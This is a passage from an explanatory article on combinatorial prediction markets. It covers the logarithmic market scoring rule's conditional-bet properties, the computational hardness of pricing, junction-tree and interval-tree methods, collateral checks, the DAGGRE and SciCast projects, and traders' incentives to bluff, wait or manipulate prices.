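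If b stays the same, a forecaster expects to earn less from a conditional forecast when its condition is less likely, because the forecast earns money only if the condition comes true. The forecaster's average profit of $19.27 when Monday is wet is worth $9.64 in advance if rain on Monday has a 50% chance. If her forecast depended instead on one exact set of answers to nine other independent yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance of a yes, the condition would hold one time in 512 and her expected profit would be less than 4 cents. Covering rare combinations adds nothing to the operator's cost partly because traders can expect to earn so little from information about them.

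### Why a conditional bet stays local

In 2007 Hanson proved that under the LMSR, a bet on A given B doesn't change the probability of B. For any further event C, it also preserves three conditional probabilities:

- the chance of C if A and B both happen;
- the chance of C if B happens without A;
- the chance of C if B doesn't happen.

The proof follows from the multiply-and-rescale rule for prices.

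1. The trader buys x shares in every state where A and B both happen and sells y shares in every state where B happens without A. The bet is void if B doesn't happen, so the trader holds no shares in those states and pays nothing overall.
2. As before, a trade costs b times the logarithm of the total used for rescaling. This trade costs nothing, so the total is 1 and the rescaling has no effect.
3. The operator therefore multiplies every price in the first group of states by exp(x/b) and every price in the second by exp(−y/b). Prices in the third group, where B doesn't happen, stay as they were.
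4. The prices in the third group add up to the probability that B doesn't happen. That probability hasn't changed, so neither has the probability of B.
5. Within each group, every price has changed by the same factor. The chance of C within a group is the total price of its states where C happens, divided by the total price of the group. The factor cancels, so this chance is the same as before.

In the rain example, the bet multiplies the chance of rain on both days by 1.6 and the chance of rain on Monday only by 0.4. These shifts can still change the overall chance of C.

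### Only the logarithmic rule has this property

The quadratic rule fails the test as soon as there are three states. Suppose candidates A, B and C have prices of 30%, 25% and 45%, and b is $100. A trader wants to bet that A will beat B if C loses, with no gain or loss if C wins. Under the quadratic rule, one such bet moves the prices as follows:

| Candidate | Old price | New price, quadratic rule | Trader's profit if this candidate wins |
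|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 45% | +$20 |
| B | 25% | 5% | −$50 |
| C | 45% | 50% | $0 |

The chance that A wins if C doesn't has risen from 54.5% to 90%, as the trader intended. But the operator's formula has also raised C's price by five points, although the trader took no risk on C and may know nothing about C. Anyone who still thinks C has a 45% chance, and accepts the new odds between A and B, can now expect to make about 46 cents at the operator's expense by correcting the price. With the LMSR, a bet that raises the same conditional chance to 90% leaves C at 45% and moves A to 49.5% and B to 5.5%.

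Hanson proved that every market scoring rule except the logarithmic one has this defect when there are three or more states. He used only the weak condition that a bet between two states, with nothing at stake in the others, must not change the prices of the others.

A short version of the proof starts from two facts about cost functions. Prices are the derivatives of C, so ∂pᵢ/∂qⱼ = ∂pⱼ/∂qᵢ. Buying complete sets doesn't change any price, so the sum of ∂pᵢ/∂qⱼ over all j is zero.

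1. In a tiny bet on state j against state k, the trader buys pₖ shares in j for every pⱼ shares sold in k, so that the net cost is zero. If this doesn't move the price of a third state i, then pₖ ∂pᵢ/∂qⱼ = pⱼ ∂pᵢ/∂qₖ. So for each i, ∂pᵢ/∂qⱼ is proportional to pⱼ.
2. By the first fact, it must also be proportional to pᵢ. So ∂pᵢ/∂qⱼ = −μpᵢpⱼ, where μ is the same for every pair of states. The second fact then gives ∂pᵢ/∂qᵢ = μpᵢ(1 − pᵢ).
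3. It follows that ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) rises at the rate μ as people buy i, falls at the same rate as they buy j, and doesn't respond at all when they buy a third state k. Since ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) doesn't depend on qₖ, its slope μ doesn't either. Any state can play the part of k, so μ is a constant.
4. Therefore ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) equals μ(qᵢ − qⱼ) plus a constant that depends on the opening prices. This is the LMSR with b = 1/μ.

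With only two states, there is no third price to disturb, so the condition rules nothing out.

Schlegel, Kwaśnicki and Mamageishvili (2022), in *Axioms for Constant Function Market Makers*, reached a similar result while comparing prediction markets with cryptocurrency exchanges. They required that the exchange rate between two assets stay the same when people trade a third asset or buy complete sets. With three or more assets and a convex cost function, only the LMSR and a market maker whose prices never move meet both requirements. Their proof doesn't assume that prices change smoothly. Hanson's theorem had already singled out the LMSR by a closely related property, though they believed theirs was the first such characterization.

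### Independence and specialists

Hanson wanted to let people correct the part of a forecast they know about without changing the rest. He observed that people who struggle to state probabilities can still say quickly and confidently which events are unrelated once something else is known. They also revise these judgments less often than the probabilities.

Suppose the rain market also covers Wednesday. Its prices imply a 70% chance of rain on Wednesday after a wet Tuesday and 20% after a dry one, whatever happened on Monday, so Wednesday is independent of Monday given Tuesday. When the forecaster bets on Tuesday given Monday, the chance of rain on Tuesday rises from 50% to 65%, which raises Wednesday's from 45% to 52.5%. The 70% and the 20% don't change, and they still don't depend on Monday. The bet leaves no prices to correct for specialists in Monday's weather or in how Wednesday's weather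 follows from Tuesday's.

Ordinary bets give less protection. Chen and colleagues show this with a tournament of four teams, in which team 1 plays team 2, team 3 plays team 4, and the winners meet in the final. Suppose all eight possible results open at equal prices, b is $100, and traders buy 100 shares in team 1 to win the tournament and 100 in team 3. The prices then imply that team 3 has a 61.6% chance of winning its first game, but only 59.4% if team 1 wins its own, even though hardly anyone would think that these two games affect each other.

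If the operator accepts only bets of the form "team 1 beats team 3 if they meet", the first-round games stay independent, and the market works like a separate market for each pair of teams. A tournament with 64 teams has 2,016 such pairs. However, traders cannot bet directly on who will win the tournament.

In *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks*, Pennock and Xia (2012) found a similar problem whenever two independent causes share an effect. In their example, each cause has a 50% chance, and the effect has a 25% chance if both causes occur and 50% otherwise. With b at $100, buying 100 shares in the effect lowers the second cause's overall chance to 46.9% and its chance given the first cause to 43.5%, so the two causes are no longer independent.

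This isn't necessarily a pricing error. If people learn that the effect is more likely than they thought, they should doubt that both causes will occur, so learning that one did is a reason to doubt the other. But it means that Hanson's theorem protects relations only from conditional bets of a particular form. As ordinary bets accumulate, a simple network of related events can become a dense one, which is harder for specialists to divide up and for computers to price.

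### Numerical quantities

Some questions have a number as their answer, such as how much the economy will grow. Hanson wanted people to be able to bet on the expected number and also use the number as a condition, as in "immigration will be high if growth is moderate". Shares that pay $1 if growth falls in a certain range work well as conditions but are clumsy for betting on the average. Shares whose payoff rises steadily with growth are good for betting on the average but clumsy as conditions.

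His compromise was a set of overlapping "sawtooth" assets. The operator chooses several points, say growth of −2%, 0%, 2% and 4%, and issues one asset for each. An asset pays $1 if growth equals its point, and the payoff falls in a straight line to zero at the neighbouring points. If growth is 1.5%, the 2% asset pays 75 cents and the 0% asset pays 25 cents. If growth is below −2% or above 4%, the asset at that end pays the full dollar. The payoffs always add up to $1, so the LMSR can price the assets as if they were outcomes, and the usual bound on the operator's loss still holds.

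If the four prices are 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%, expected growth is 1.4%, which is the sum of each price times its point, provided growth stays within the range. A trader can also bet on immigration given growth near 2%. If growth is 1.5%, three quarters of that bet counts.

The operator can add more points while the market is open and convert the assets people already hold. But finer divisions let traders make a more informative final forecast, which can increase the operator's expected loss.

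## Computing prices and checking collateral in large markets

To price a bet on a combination of events, the operator of a joint LMSR has to add up a term for every joint state, and thirty yes-or-no events have about a billion. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) proposes letting traders add propositions to such a market while it is running. Adding a proposition at 50% does not change existing prices, but it doubles the number of states. Brown and McCormick have not fully tested their proposal for large networks.

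Hanson described an exact method for small markets. The operator stores one probability for each state and, for each user, the amount that user would have if that state came true. When a user buys shares in an event, the operator adds the shares' payoff to that user's amount in each state where the event happens. Once the answer to a question is known, the operator deletes the states that the answer rules out and rescales the remaining probabilities.

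The operator can also avoid rounding errors by working only with fractions. Suppose it scores forecasts with β log₂ p, where β is $100, and stores a user's wealth w in each state as 2^(w/β). A deposit of $100 is stored as 2. If the user then moves a forecast from 1/2 to 3/4, the operator multiplies the stored number by 3/2 in states where the event happens and by 1/2 in states where it doesn't. The results are 3, which represents $158.50, and 1, which represents $0. The user is solvent as long as no stored number falls below 1.

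In 2003 Hanson considered this feasible for about a dozen questions with a handful of answers each, and infeasible beyond about a billion states. In *Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2008), he still called the task easy for up to millions of numbers and listed many open problems beyond that. Users' accounts take up most of the space. With thirty yes-or-no events and 1,000 users, the operator would have to store about a trillion amounts.

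### Why pricing is hard in general

A faster method would have to find the sum without visiting every state. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues proved in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) that LMSR pricing is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows an efficient way to count them, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

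The result holds even if the operator accepts only very simple bets, such as "at least one of these two things will happen". The proof turns a puzzle into a series of purchases. Take three events, A, B and C, and three clues:

- A or B happens, or both do;
- C happens, or A doesn't;
- B and C don't both happen.

Suppose b is $100 and traders buy 207.94 shares in each clue, starting from equal prices. Each state has a weight, exp(q/b), where q is the number of shares that pay off in that state. Each purchase multiplies the weight by 8 in every state that satisfies the clue. Two states satisfy all three clues (B alone, and A with C), so each has a weight of 512. The other six each satisfy two clues and have a weight of 64. The total weight is 1,408, which divided by 512 is 2.75. Rounding down gives 2, the number of solutions.

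Rounding down works because there are only eight states, so the weights of the wrong answers can never add up to 512. An operator who can calculate what the traders owe, which is 100 ln(1,408/8) or $517.05, can therefore work out the number of solutions. With N events, the same argument uses Nb ln 2 shares in each clue, which is only 2,079 shares for thirty events, so the difficulty doesn't depend on very large trades.

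Chen and colleagues proved similar results for rankings, such as the finishing order of a horse race. Pricing is #P-hard even if people can bet only that a given horse will finish in a given place, or only that one horse will beat another. For bets on a horse's place, an auctioneer who only matches traders with one another can do so efficiently, so the difficulty comes from having to quote a price when nobody has offered to take the other side.

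These worst-case results leave room for approximations and for markets with a convenient structure. For bets on a horse's place, Chen and colleagues proposed storing only a table of the chances that each horse finishes in each place. With twenty horses, the operator stores 400 numbers instead of one for each of the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings. After a small purchase, the operator increases the relevant entries, then repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to 1. The operator's loss is still bounded, but the prices differ from the LMSR's. With two horses, a purchase that would move the exact LMSR price from 50% to 66.7% moves the approximate price to 58.6%.

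### Networks with few links

Most events have little to do with one another, and a Bayesian network takes advantage of this. It is a diagram with arrows to each question from its parents, the few questions it depends on directly. For each question, the operator stores the chance of each answer given every combination of the parents' answers. If thirty yes-or-no questions have at most two parents each, 120 numbers are enough to determine the probabilities of all billion states.

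In the rain market, arrows run from Monday to Tuesday and from Tuesday to Wednesday. The chance of rain on Tuesday is 80% after a wet Monday and 50% after a dry one. After the bet that raised Monday's chance to 60%, the operator can calculate Tuesday's as 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 68%. The same calculation for Wednesday, with 70% after a wet Tuesday and 20% after a dry one, gives 54%. For a chain of thirty days, the operator would do this calculation 29 times. The operator can then use the usual formula to calculate the cost of any number of shares in an event from its price alone.

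This works whenever there is at most one path between any two questions. Hanson observed that the networks people find plausible usually have few links per question but still contain loops. The standard remedy is a junction tree, which puts closely related questions into overlapping groups and connects the groups without loops, so that changes can pass from one to the next. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the largest group. A group of five yes-or-no questions needs 32 numbers, and a group of twenty needs about a million.

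*Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Laskey, Sun and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with eighteen questions about Arctic ice, sardines, invasive insects and other environmental topics. A full list of joint states would have over 200 billion entries, but the network needs only about 1,500 probabilities. No group in its junction tree contains more than four questions.

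The operator can price a bet exactly and with little computation if all the bet's questions are in one group. A bet that connects questions in different groups changes the network, and each new link can make the groups larger. SciCast, a market that used this kind of network, let users add links but required a minimum investment, which was higher for links that needed more computation.

### Exploiting approximate prices

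An operator could accept every kind of bet by estimating the prices it can't calculate. Hanson warned that this might turn the operator into a "money pump". Suppose the estimates are 50 cents for a share in A, 30 cents for "A and B" and 22 cents for "A without B". The last two together pay the same as a share in A. A trader can buy one share in A for 50 cents, sell one share in each of the other two for a total of 52 cents, and keep about 2 cents whatever happens.

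The purchase and the sales cancel, so the number of shares outstanding in every state is unchanged. An algorithm that makes the same error each time will quote the same prices again, and the trader can repeat the trades indefinitely, whereas trading on an ordinary pricing mistake moves the price until the profit disappears. Hanson thought that such patterns of trades might be hard to find and the gains small, and that an alert manager could catch people using them, but he doubted that this would reassure whoever was funding the market.

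The operator could accept only bets that it can price exactly, but this might rule out most of the bets people want to make. Hanson preferred to run several LMSR market makers, each covering some of the questions and calculating its own prices exactly. Their prices may be inconsistent, but each market maker has a fixed worst-case loss, so the total loss can't exceed the sum of these worst-case losses.

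Suppose one market maker covers Monday and Tuesday and another covers Tuesday and Wednesday, both with b at $100. The first prices rain on Tuesday at 65% and the second at 50%. A trader can buy 30.95 shares from the second for $16.67 and sell them to the first for $19.00, making a riskless profit of $2.33. These trades move both prices to 57.7%, so the profit can't be repeated.

The operator can make these trades itself and keep the profit. Each trade may create a price difference with another market maker, so the operator continues through the network until the remaining differences are small, and leaves those to the traders. A trader who wants to bet on Tuesday alone trades with both market makers at once.

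Covering a question twice raises the operator's maximum loss. If all prices start equal, the two market makers can lose up to $277.26 in total, compared with $207.94 for a single market maker covering all three days. Neither market maker can take a bet on Wednesday's outcome given Monday's, so the operator has to guess in advance which questions people will want to connect.

### Trees for ranges and totals

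Some questions have so many possible answers that even one is hard to price. If people can bet on any range of a stock index, measured to the cent, there may be half a million outcomes. *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities* (Dudík, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows how to calculate exact LMSR prices for such bets without adding up all the outcomes.

The method divides the range of outcomes into a tree of smaller and smaller parts. When someone buys a range, the operator records the purchase at the few parts that make up that range, without updating each outcome inside them. Each part also stores a running total of the weights within it.

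In a range with four equal quarters and b at $100, each quarter starts with a weight of 1. A trader buys 69.31 shares in the upper half, and the operator records a multiplier of 2 for that half. Another trader buys 69.31 shares in the top quarter, which gets its own multiplier of 2. The upper half's total weight is now 2 × (1 + 2 × 1), or 6, and the lower half's is still 2, so the upper half's price is 6/8, or 75%. The top quarter's weight is 2 × 2, or 4, so its price is 4/8, or 50%.

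Because the tree stays balanced, the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of endpoints that traders have used. Doubling the number of endpoints adds about one level. Half a million outcomes need a tree of about twenty levels.

Dudík and colleagues proposed running LMSR markets at different levels of detail to limit the operator's loss. Prices at different levels can conflict, so after each trade the market maker removes the conflicts by buying at one level and selling at another, and passes the proceeds to the trader. Removing the conflicts also takes time proportional to the number of levels.

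*Combinatorial prediction markets for event hierarchies* (Guo and Pennock, 2009) considers bets on totals, such as the number of page views in one section of a website. Computing LMSR prices is hard if people can bet on the total for any set of pages, but manageable if they can bet only on sections in a fixed hierarchy, with weights the operator chose in advance. This is because the operator can calculate the probabilities for each section from those for its parts.

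### How fast can pricing be?

*Designing Automated Market Makers for Combinatorial Securities* (Hossain, Wang and Yu, 2024) connects these special cases to a well-studied problem in geometry. An LMSR operator only has to add up the weights of an event's states or multiply them all by the same factor. The geometry problem is to do the same two things quickly to the numbers attached to a set of points. The paper proves that a fast method for either problem gives a fast method for the other.

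Their results include the following, where n is the number of states. The last column leaves out constant factors.

| Permitted bets | Work per trade | With a million states |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges of one quantity | log n | 20 steps |
| Ranges of two quantities at once | n^(1/2) | 1,000 steps |
| Ranges of five quantities at once | n^(4/5) | 63,000 steps |
| Any set of states, by adding them all up | n | 1,000,000 steps |

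No method can improve on log n for one quantity. For two quantities, Hossain and colleagues showed that a method of comparable speed would also make it possible to multiply large matrices much faster than any known method can. That would be a major discovery, so it seems unlikely, although the argument doesn't rule out something faster than n^(1/2). With the quadratic rule, computing time for two quantities on a regular grid grows only with the square of log n, so the LMSR's advantages for conditional bets come with slower computation.

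The VC dimension allows a more general comparison of betting languages. It is the largest number of states from which the permitted bets can pick out every possible subset. For bets on ranges of one quantity, it is 2, because no range can include the lowest and highest of three values without the middle one. If the dimension stays bounded as the market grows, the operator can do better than adding up every state. If it grows without limit, no method that uses memory proportional to the number of states can do better.

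If all states open at equal prices and people bet only on single yes-or-no events, the events stay independent, and the operator can price each one separately with the two-outcome formula. Hossain and colleagues concluded that no fast exact method exists even for bets on single events, but their bound allows the market to open at any prices, which may link the events in complicated ways.

A method that takes fewer than n steps, where n is the number of states, can still be too slow. Sixty yes-or-no events have about 10¹⁸ states, so even a method that takes √n steps would need about a billion.

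The operator also has to build a suitable tree before trading starts, which can be slow when the permitted bets have no simple geometric pattern. *Low-Crossing Spanning Paths via Quasi-Uniform Sampling and their Applications* (Csikós and Mustafa, 2026) reduced this work to roughly mn + n² steps for n states and m permitted bets. With a million states and a million bets about as complex as ranges of two quantities, building the tree takes about 10¹² steps instead of about 10¹⁸. The amount of computation per trade stays the same.

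### Checking that users can pay

Even when prices are exact, users may be unable to pay when they lose, so Hanson's rule is that no user may have negative wealth in any state. Before approving a change in prices from p to p′, the operator checks that the user's wealth in each state i, plus b ln(pᵢ′/pᵢ), is at least zero.

The simplest policy is to set aside enough cash for the worst outcome of each bet separately, but this can tie up money that isn't at risk. In an example from Laskey and colleagues, a user with $10 pays $7 for a security that pays $10 if A happens, and $3 for one that pays $10 if it doesn't. The user is certain to get $10 back, but a system that counts only cash would block the user from trading again until the outcome is known.

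Earlier bets can also serve as collateral when their value is less certain. Suppose the rain forecaster starts with $100 and makes her earlier bet on Tuesday's weather given a wet Monday. She then lowers the market's probability of rain on Tuesday given a dry Monday from 50% to 20%.

| | Wealth after the first bet | Wealth after both bets |
|---|---|---|
| Rain on both days | $147.00 | $147.00 |
| Rain on Monday only | $8.37 | $8.37 |
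| Rain on Tuesday only | $100.00 | $8.37 |
| Dry on both days | $100.00 | $147.00 |

Each bet can lose $91.63, so an operator who treated them separately would demand $183.26 in collateral. But Monday can't be both wet and dry, so the trader can lose only one of the bets, and her $100 covers both. She can still use the remaining $8.37 for other bets. The operator can also use her lowest wealth with and without rain on Tuesday to tell her in advance how far she may move the price of rain that day, which is anywhere from 46% to 54%.

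Reusing collateral matters most for forecasts with unlikely conditions. In the earlier example, where a forecast depended on the exact answers to nine other questions, the forecaster had to set aside $91.63 for an expected profit of less than 4 cents. If she has an equally good forecast for each of the 512 possible sets of answers, she can back them all with the same $91.63 instead of nearly $47,000, because exactly one condition will come true. Her total expected profit is then $19.27.

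It is hard to find a user's lowest wealth among billions of states. Hanson suggested that in complicated cases users could supply their own proof that a bet was covered, since checking a proof is often easier than finding one. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, by Sun, Hanson and colleagues, gives a manageable way for the operator to do the search. A trade multiplies each state's price by pᵢ′/pᵢ, and it multiplies exp(wealth/b) in that state by the same factor. So if users start with cash and every bet stays within one group of a junction tree, a second tree with the same groups can describe a user's wealth. The operator finds the lowest wealth by passing minimum values from group to group.

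Most users bet on only a few questions, so giving each one a tree that covers the whole market is wasteful. *SciCast* (Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, 2015) describes two smaller structures that include only the questions a user has traded. One is a simple two-level tree, which is fast when the user's bets have few questions in common. The other is a junction tree built from the user's bets, which is slightly slower in easy cases but can be exponentially faster for long chains of related bets. When many bets overlap, the simple tree may only give a lower bound on the user's wealth. The operator is still safe but may refuse a bet that the user could have covered.

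Changes to the network can cause problems for people who have already traded. If someone removes a link between two questions, a user with an old bet on that link may have to restore the link before undoing the bet. Hanson considered taxing such changes but decided to allow them because they may also improve the forecast. He advised users not to hold these bets for too long.

### DAGGRE and SciCast

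Researchers at George Mason University used these methods in two public markets funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community.

DAGGRE took forecasts on foreign events from September 2011 to May 2013. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) reports that it had about 100 questions open at a time and about 300 users a month. The project paid users a total of $3,000 a month, none of it based on accuracy. DAGGRE used junction trees for both prices and users' wealth.

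SciCast, its successor, covered science and technology. By the start of 2015 it had over 10,000 users, about 800 questions and about 200 forecasts a day. Each question therefore received a new forecast every four days on average, so traders using an order book would have waited a long time for someone to trade with. SciCast still used the network to compute prices, but it tracked wealth with a simpler method that merged the records of a user's related bets.

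The software handled this scale well. Laskey and colleagues ran live markets with 600 questions and simulated ones with over 10,000, and let users reuse their collateral in both. Keeping people active was harder. Most SciCast users played for points, and badges and thank-you notes made little difference. Small cash payments for activity produced sharp spikes in trading, but they rewarded people for forecasts regardless of their quality. In November 2014 the team began a four-month contest that rewarded accuracy instead, paying $2,250 in Amazon credit to each of the top 15 participants and $225 to each of the next 135.

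## When traders have reason to report honestly

The LMSR rewards honesty only under certain conditions. A trader does best by moving the price exactly to their own belief if they:

- care only about their expected winnings;
- have enough money to complete the trade;
- will not trade in this market again;
- gain or lose nothing elsewhere because of the price.

Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009) prove in *Gaming Prediction Markets* that a trader does best by reporting their true belief on their last turn, even if they have traded before, because nothing they do then can change the payoff from their earlier trades. That belief includes whatever the trader has learned from the price.

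*Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) shows that every proper scoring rule has its own measure of what a false report costs. Under the logarithmic rule, a trader who believes p and reports r gives up an average of b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from r, the same measure that gives the operator's average loss. With b at $100, a trader who believes the chance is 50% gives up $51.08 on average by reporting 90%, $8.72 by reporting 70%, 50 cents by reporting 55% and 2 cents by reporting 51%. The cost of a small error grows roughly with its square, so traders lose very little by misreporting slightly and much more by misreporting widely.

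### Bluffing and waiting

A trader who will have another turn may profit from misleading the others first. Chen and colleagues use a game in which Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private, then bet on whether both coins came up heads. Suppose the coins are fair, the price opens at 25% and b is $100. Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again.

If Alice has tails, she knows that the answer is No. She can sell Yes shares until the price is almost zero, for a profit of $28.77. Or she can pretend to have heads and buy until the price reaches 50%, which loses her $40.55. If Bob has heads and believes her, he will think Yes is certain and push the price up to, say, 99%. Alice then sells until the price is almost zero and makes $460.52. Bob has heads half the time, so the bluff earns her $189.71 on average, after subtracting the $40.55.

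Bob should expect this bluff. Chen and colleagues restrict Alice's first move to either the honest one or the one she would make with heads, then look for an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. With fair coins, she bluffs a third of the time when she has tails. Bob allows for this, so when he has heads and sees a price of 50%, he raises it only to 75%. A bluff now earns Alice $28.77, the same as honesty. But Bob's doubts also help her when she does have heads, because she can buy again at 75%.

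Alice does even better if she can wait. Suppose she leaves the price at 25% whatever her coin shows. Bob then moves it to 50% if he has heads and almost to zero if he has tails. If the price is near zero, Alice has nothing left to do, but if it is 50%, she knows the answer and makes $69.31 by correcting the price.

| Alice's first move | Alice's average profit | Bob's average profit |
|---|---|---|
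| Honest | $21.58 | $34.66 |
| Sometimes bluffs, and Bob allows for it | $28.77 | $27.47 |
| Waits | $34.66 | $21.58 |

Alice's and Bob's profits always add up to about $56 because the final price reflects both coins. Alice trades last and collects whatever Bob doesn't, so her best first move is the one that minimizes Bob's profit.

### A race to trade or a race to wait

Alice's coin is worth $21.58 if she uses it before Bob trades and $34.66 if she uses it afterwards. Economists call such pieces of information complements because each is worth more once the other is known. When each is worth less instead, they are substitutes, like the two weather models in the section on the operator's loss. The first trader to use one of those models earned $19.27 on average and the second only $12.65, so the owner of such a model should trade at once.

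Chen and colleagues proved a general version of this for questions with two answers. They assume that the signals are conditionally independent, meaning that if you knew the true answer, learning one trader's signal would tell you nothing about another's. Their example is a batch of products in which 1% break within a month if the materials are good and 10% if they are poor. Each customer sees only whether their own product broke. If every signal is informative and different signals lead to different beliefs, then in the only equilibrium all traders report honestly at their first opportunity.

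The proof for two traders uses entropy, the measure of uncertainty that also gives the operator's expected loss. If Alice moves first, Bob's average profit is

b × [entropy of Bob's signal given Alice's move − entropy of Bob's signal given the answer].

Alice can affect only the first term, and an honest move makes it as small as possible by revealing everything she knows. For the weather models, the first term is $62.69 after an honest move and $69.31 if she waits. The second term is $50.04 either way. An honest move therefore cuts Bob's profit from $19.27 to $12.65.

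The opposite case is unconditional independence, where one trader's signal doesn't help predict another's but the signals jointly determine the answer, as with the coins or the votes in an election. Chen and colleagues proved that reporting honestly right away is not an equilibrium in this case, as long as each trader's signal matters whatever the others know. If trading can continue forever, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of trades.

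In *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, Gao, Zhang and Chen proved that when the number of turns is fixed, in every equilibrium each trader keeps their information private until everyone whose last turn comes earlier has finished. Suppose three traders take three turns each, in a fixed order. The second trader reveals nothing before turn 8, and the third reveals nothing before turn 9. The first may also wait until turn 7, her last. The proof requires a slightly stronger condition on the signals. The coin game doesn't meet it, because Alice's coin is irrelevant if Bob has tails, but waiting is still her best policy there.

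Every trader reports honestly on their last turn, so the price reflects all their information by the time the market closes. Delay therefore matters little if the operator needs only a closing forecast, but a great deal if they consult the price every day.

Most evidence in real markets probably fits neither pattern exactly. For example, two analysts may have read some of the same reports but also know different things. Gao and colleagues found that immediate honesty is an equilibrium in some of these mixed cases, but they have no general rule for them. Rahul Sami, who co-wrote *Gaming Prediction Markets*, was pessimistic in The University Record's *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows*: "It could happen quite widely that bluffing is profitable."

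Chen and colleagues proposed discounting later trades to discourage delay. If the operator paid only 60% of the usual score on Alice's second trade, waiting would earn her $20.79 on average, less than she would earn by reporting honestly at once. They proved that with discounting, the price approaches the fully informed forecast exponentially fast in every equilibrium, even if trading has no end. But discounting also gives someone who learns something late in the market less reason to trade on it.

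### Whether the price ends up right

Ostrovsky's 2012 theorem applies whether traders bluff, wait or trade honestly. It assumes that a finite number of risk-neutral traders start from the same prior beliefs, receive private information and take turns indefinitely under a strictly proper scoring rule such as the LMSR's. In every equilibrium, the price converges to the value the share would have if the traders pooled all their information. According to *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, this holds for any opening price and with or without discounting, provided the share is "separable".

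A share is not separable if, for some prior belief and some price v, every trader expects the share to be worth v whatever they have privately learned, even though its true value differs from v in at least one case they consider possible. Traders can then get stuck at a wrong price because nobody has a reason to trade.

Conitzer's *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* gives an example that amounts to asking whether two fair coins match, when Alice sees only one and Bob sees only the other. Together they know the answer, but each of them thinks the chance is 50% whatever their own coin shows, so a price that starts at 50% never moves.

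A share that pays if both coins are heads is separable. Anyone with tails knows it is worthless, so the price could stop moving only at zero. At that price, a trader with heads would buy unless they were sure the other coin was tails.

Conitzer calls the matching example a knife-edge case. If Bob's coin has a 51% chance of heads, Alice will move the price to 51% when she has heads and 49% when she has tails. Bob can then work out what she has and move the price to the right answer. But with b at $100, Alice expects to make only 2 cents from her first move. A real trader might not bother, which would leave the price at 50%.

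The operator could avoid this problem by asking people for their evidence instead of a price. Conitzer describes a mechanism that combines the reports itself and pays each person according to how much their evidence improves the forecast. This would solve the matching problem, but the operator would need to know in advance how every possible piece of evidence should change the forecast. Conitzer concedes that this is probably impractical.

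The theorem describes what happens in any equilibrium, but Gao and colleagues note that nobody had shown one always exists in these endless markets. The theorem also gives no limit on how long the price takes to converge, and it assumes traders are risk-neutral. Gao and colleagues report that Iyer and others found a corresponding condition for risk-averse traders.

### Cautious traders and small budgets

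How far short of their belief a cautious trader stops is easy to calculate for someone with the same attitude to risk as Chen and Pennock's dealer. Each share they buy makes a further win less valuable to them, because they will already be richer if the answer is Yes. If they start with no shares and have a risk tolerance of a, the earlier formula for market-maker bias implies that they move the price by a fraction

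a/(a + b)

of the distance to their belief, measured in log-odds.

A trader with too little cash stops trading when the money runs out. The table shows where the price ends up if it starts at 50%, b is $100 and the trader believes the chance is 70%.

| Trader | Final price |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, with at least $51.08 | 70.0% |
| Risk tolerance of $1,000 | 68.4% |
| Risk tolerance of $100 | 60.4% |
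| Risk tolerance of $20 | 53.5% |
| Risk-neutral, with $40 | 66.5% |
| Risk-neutral, with $10 | 54.8% |

A trader who is cautious or short of money still moves the price in the right direction, and others who share the belief can move it further. The problem is harder for traders who try to learn from the price, because the theorems about honesty and pooled information assume that people can work out what a trader knows from the price at which that trader stopped. But a price of 60% could come from a confident trader who is cautious or short of money, or from a bold one who thinks 60% is right.

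### Stakes outside the market

Some traders care about the price itself, such as a campaign that wants its candidate to look popular or a manager who wants a project to look on schedule. They should expect to lose money each time they distort the price. If the true chance is 50% and b is $100, pushing the price to 70% costs $51.08, of which the manipulator should expect to lose $8.72. Anyone who moves the price back to 50% can expect to earn the same $8.72. The manipulator then has to pay again to restore the false price, and these losses in effect add to the operator's subsidy for informed traders.

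This defence depends on other traders recognizing the manipulation, and they may mistake it for new information. Gao and colleagues cite studies of order-book markets in which manipulation succeeded and others in which prices resisted it. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* describes a field experiment in which Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly shocked prices in 817 prediction markets, and the effects were still present 60 days later.

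Small distortions are harder to prevent because they cost so little. Suppose a trader believes the chance is 50% but gains s dollars times the final price from some outside interest, and nobody trades afterwards. The best price r for this trader satisfies

(r − 0.5) / [r(1 − r)] = s/b.

If b is $100 and the trader gains 50 cents for each percentage point, so that s is $50, they will move the price to 61.8%. If they gain only 5 cents per point, they will still move it to 51.2%. Any outside interest, however small, distorts the report. Raising b reduces the distortion but increases the market maker's worst-case loss.

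Outside interests can also keep people from trading at all. Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan (2016), in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, point out that employees may hesitate to bet against their own team for fear of insulting colleagues or angering managers. The market price then reflects the good news but not the bad. They cite Cowgill and Zitzewitz, who found a bias towards optimism in Google's internal markets.

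Cummings and colleagues considered adding enough random noise to the prices that nobody could infer much about any single trade. But the noise creates wrong prices that traders can exploit. The researchers proved that, under general conditions, a market maker cannot both limit its losses and protect traders in this way unless the protection weakens very quickly as trades accumulate.

Prizes for accuracy can distort forecasts too. SciCast's contest paid ten times as much for fifteenth place as for sixteenth. Near the end, someone in sixteenth place had reason to make a risky bet against their own beliefs, because a lucky win would add $2,025 to their prize and dropping a few places would cost them nothing.

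### Tests with people and AI agents

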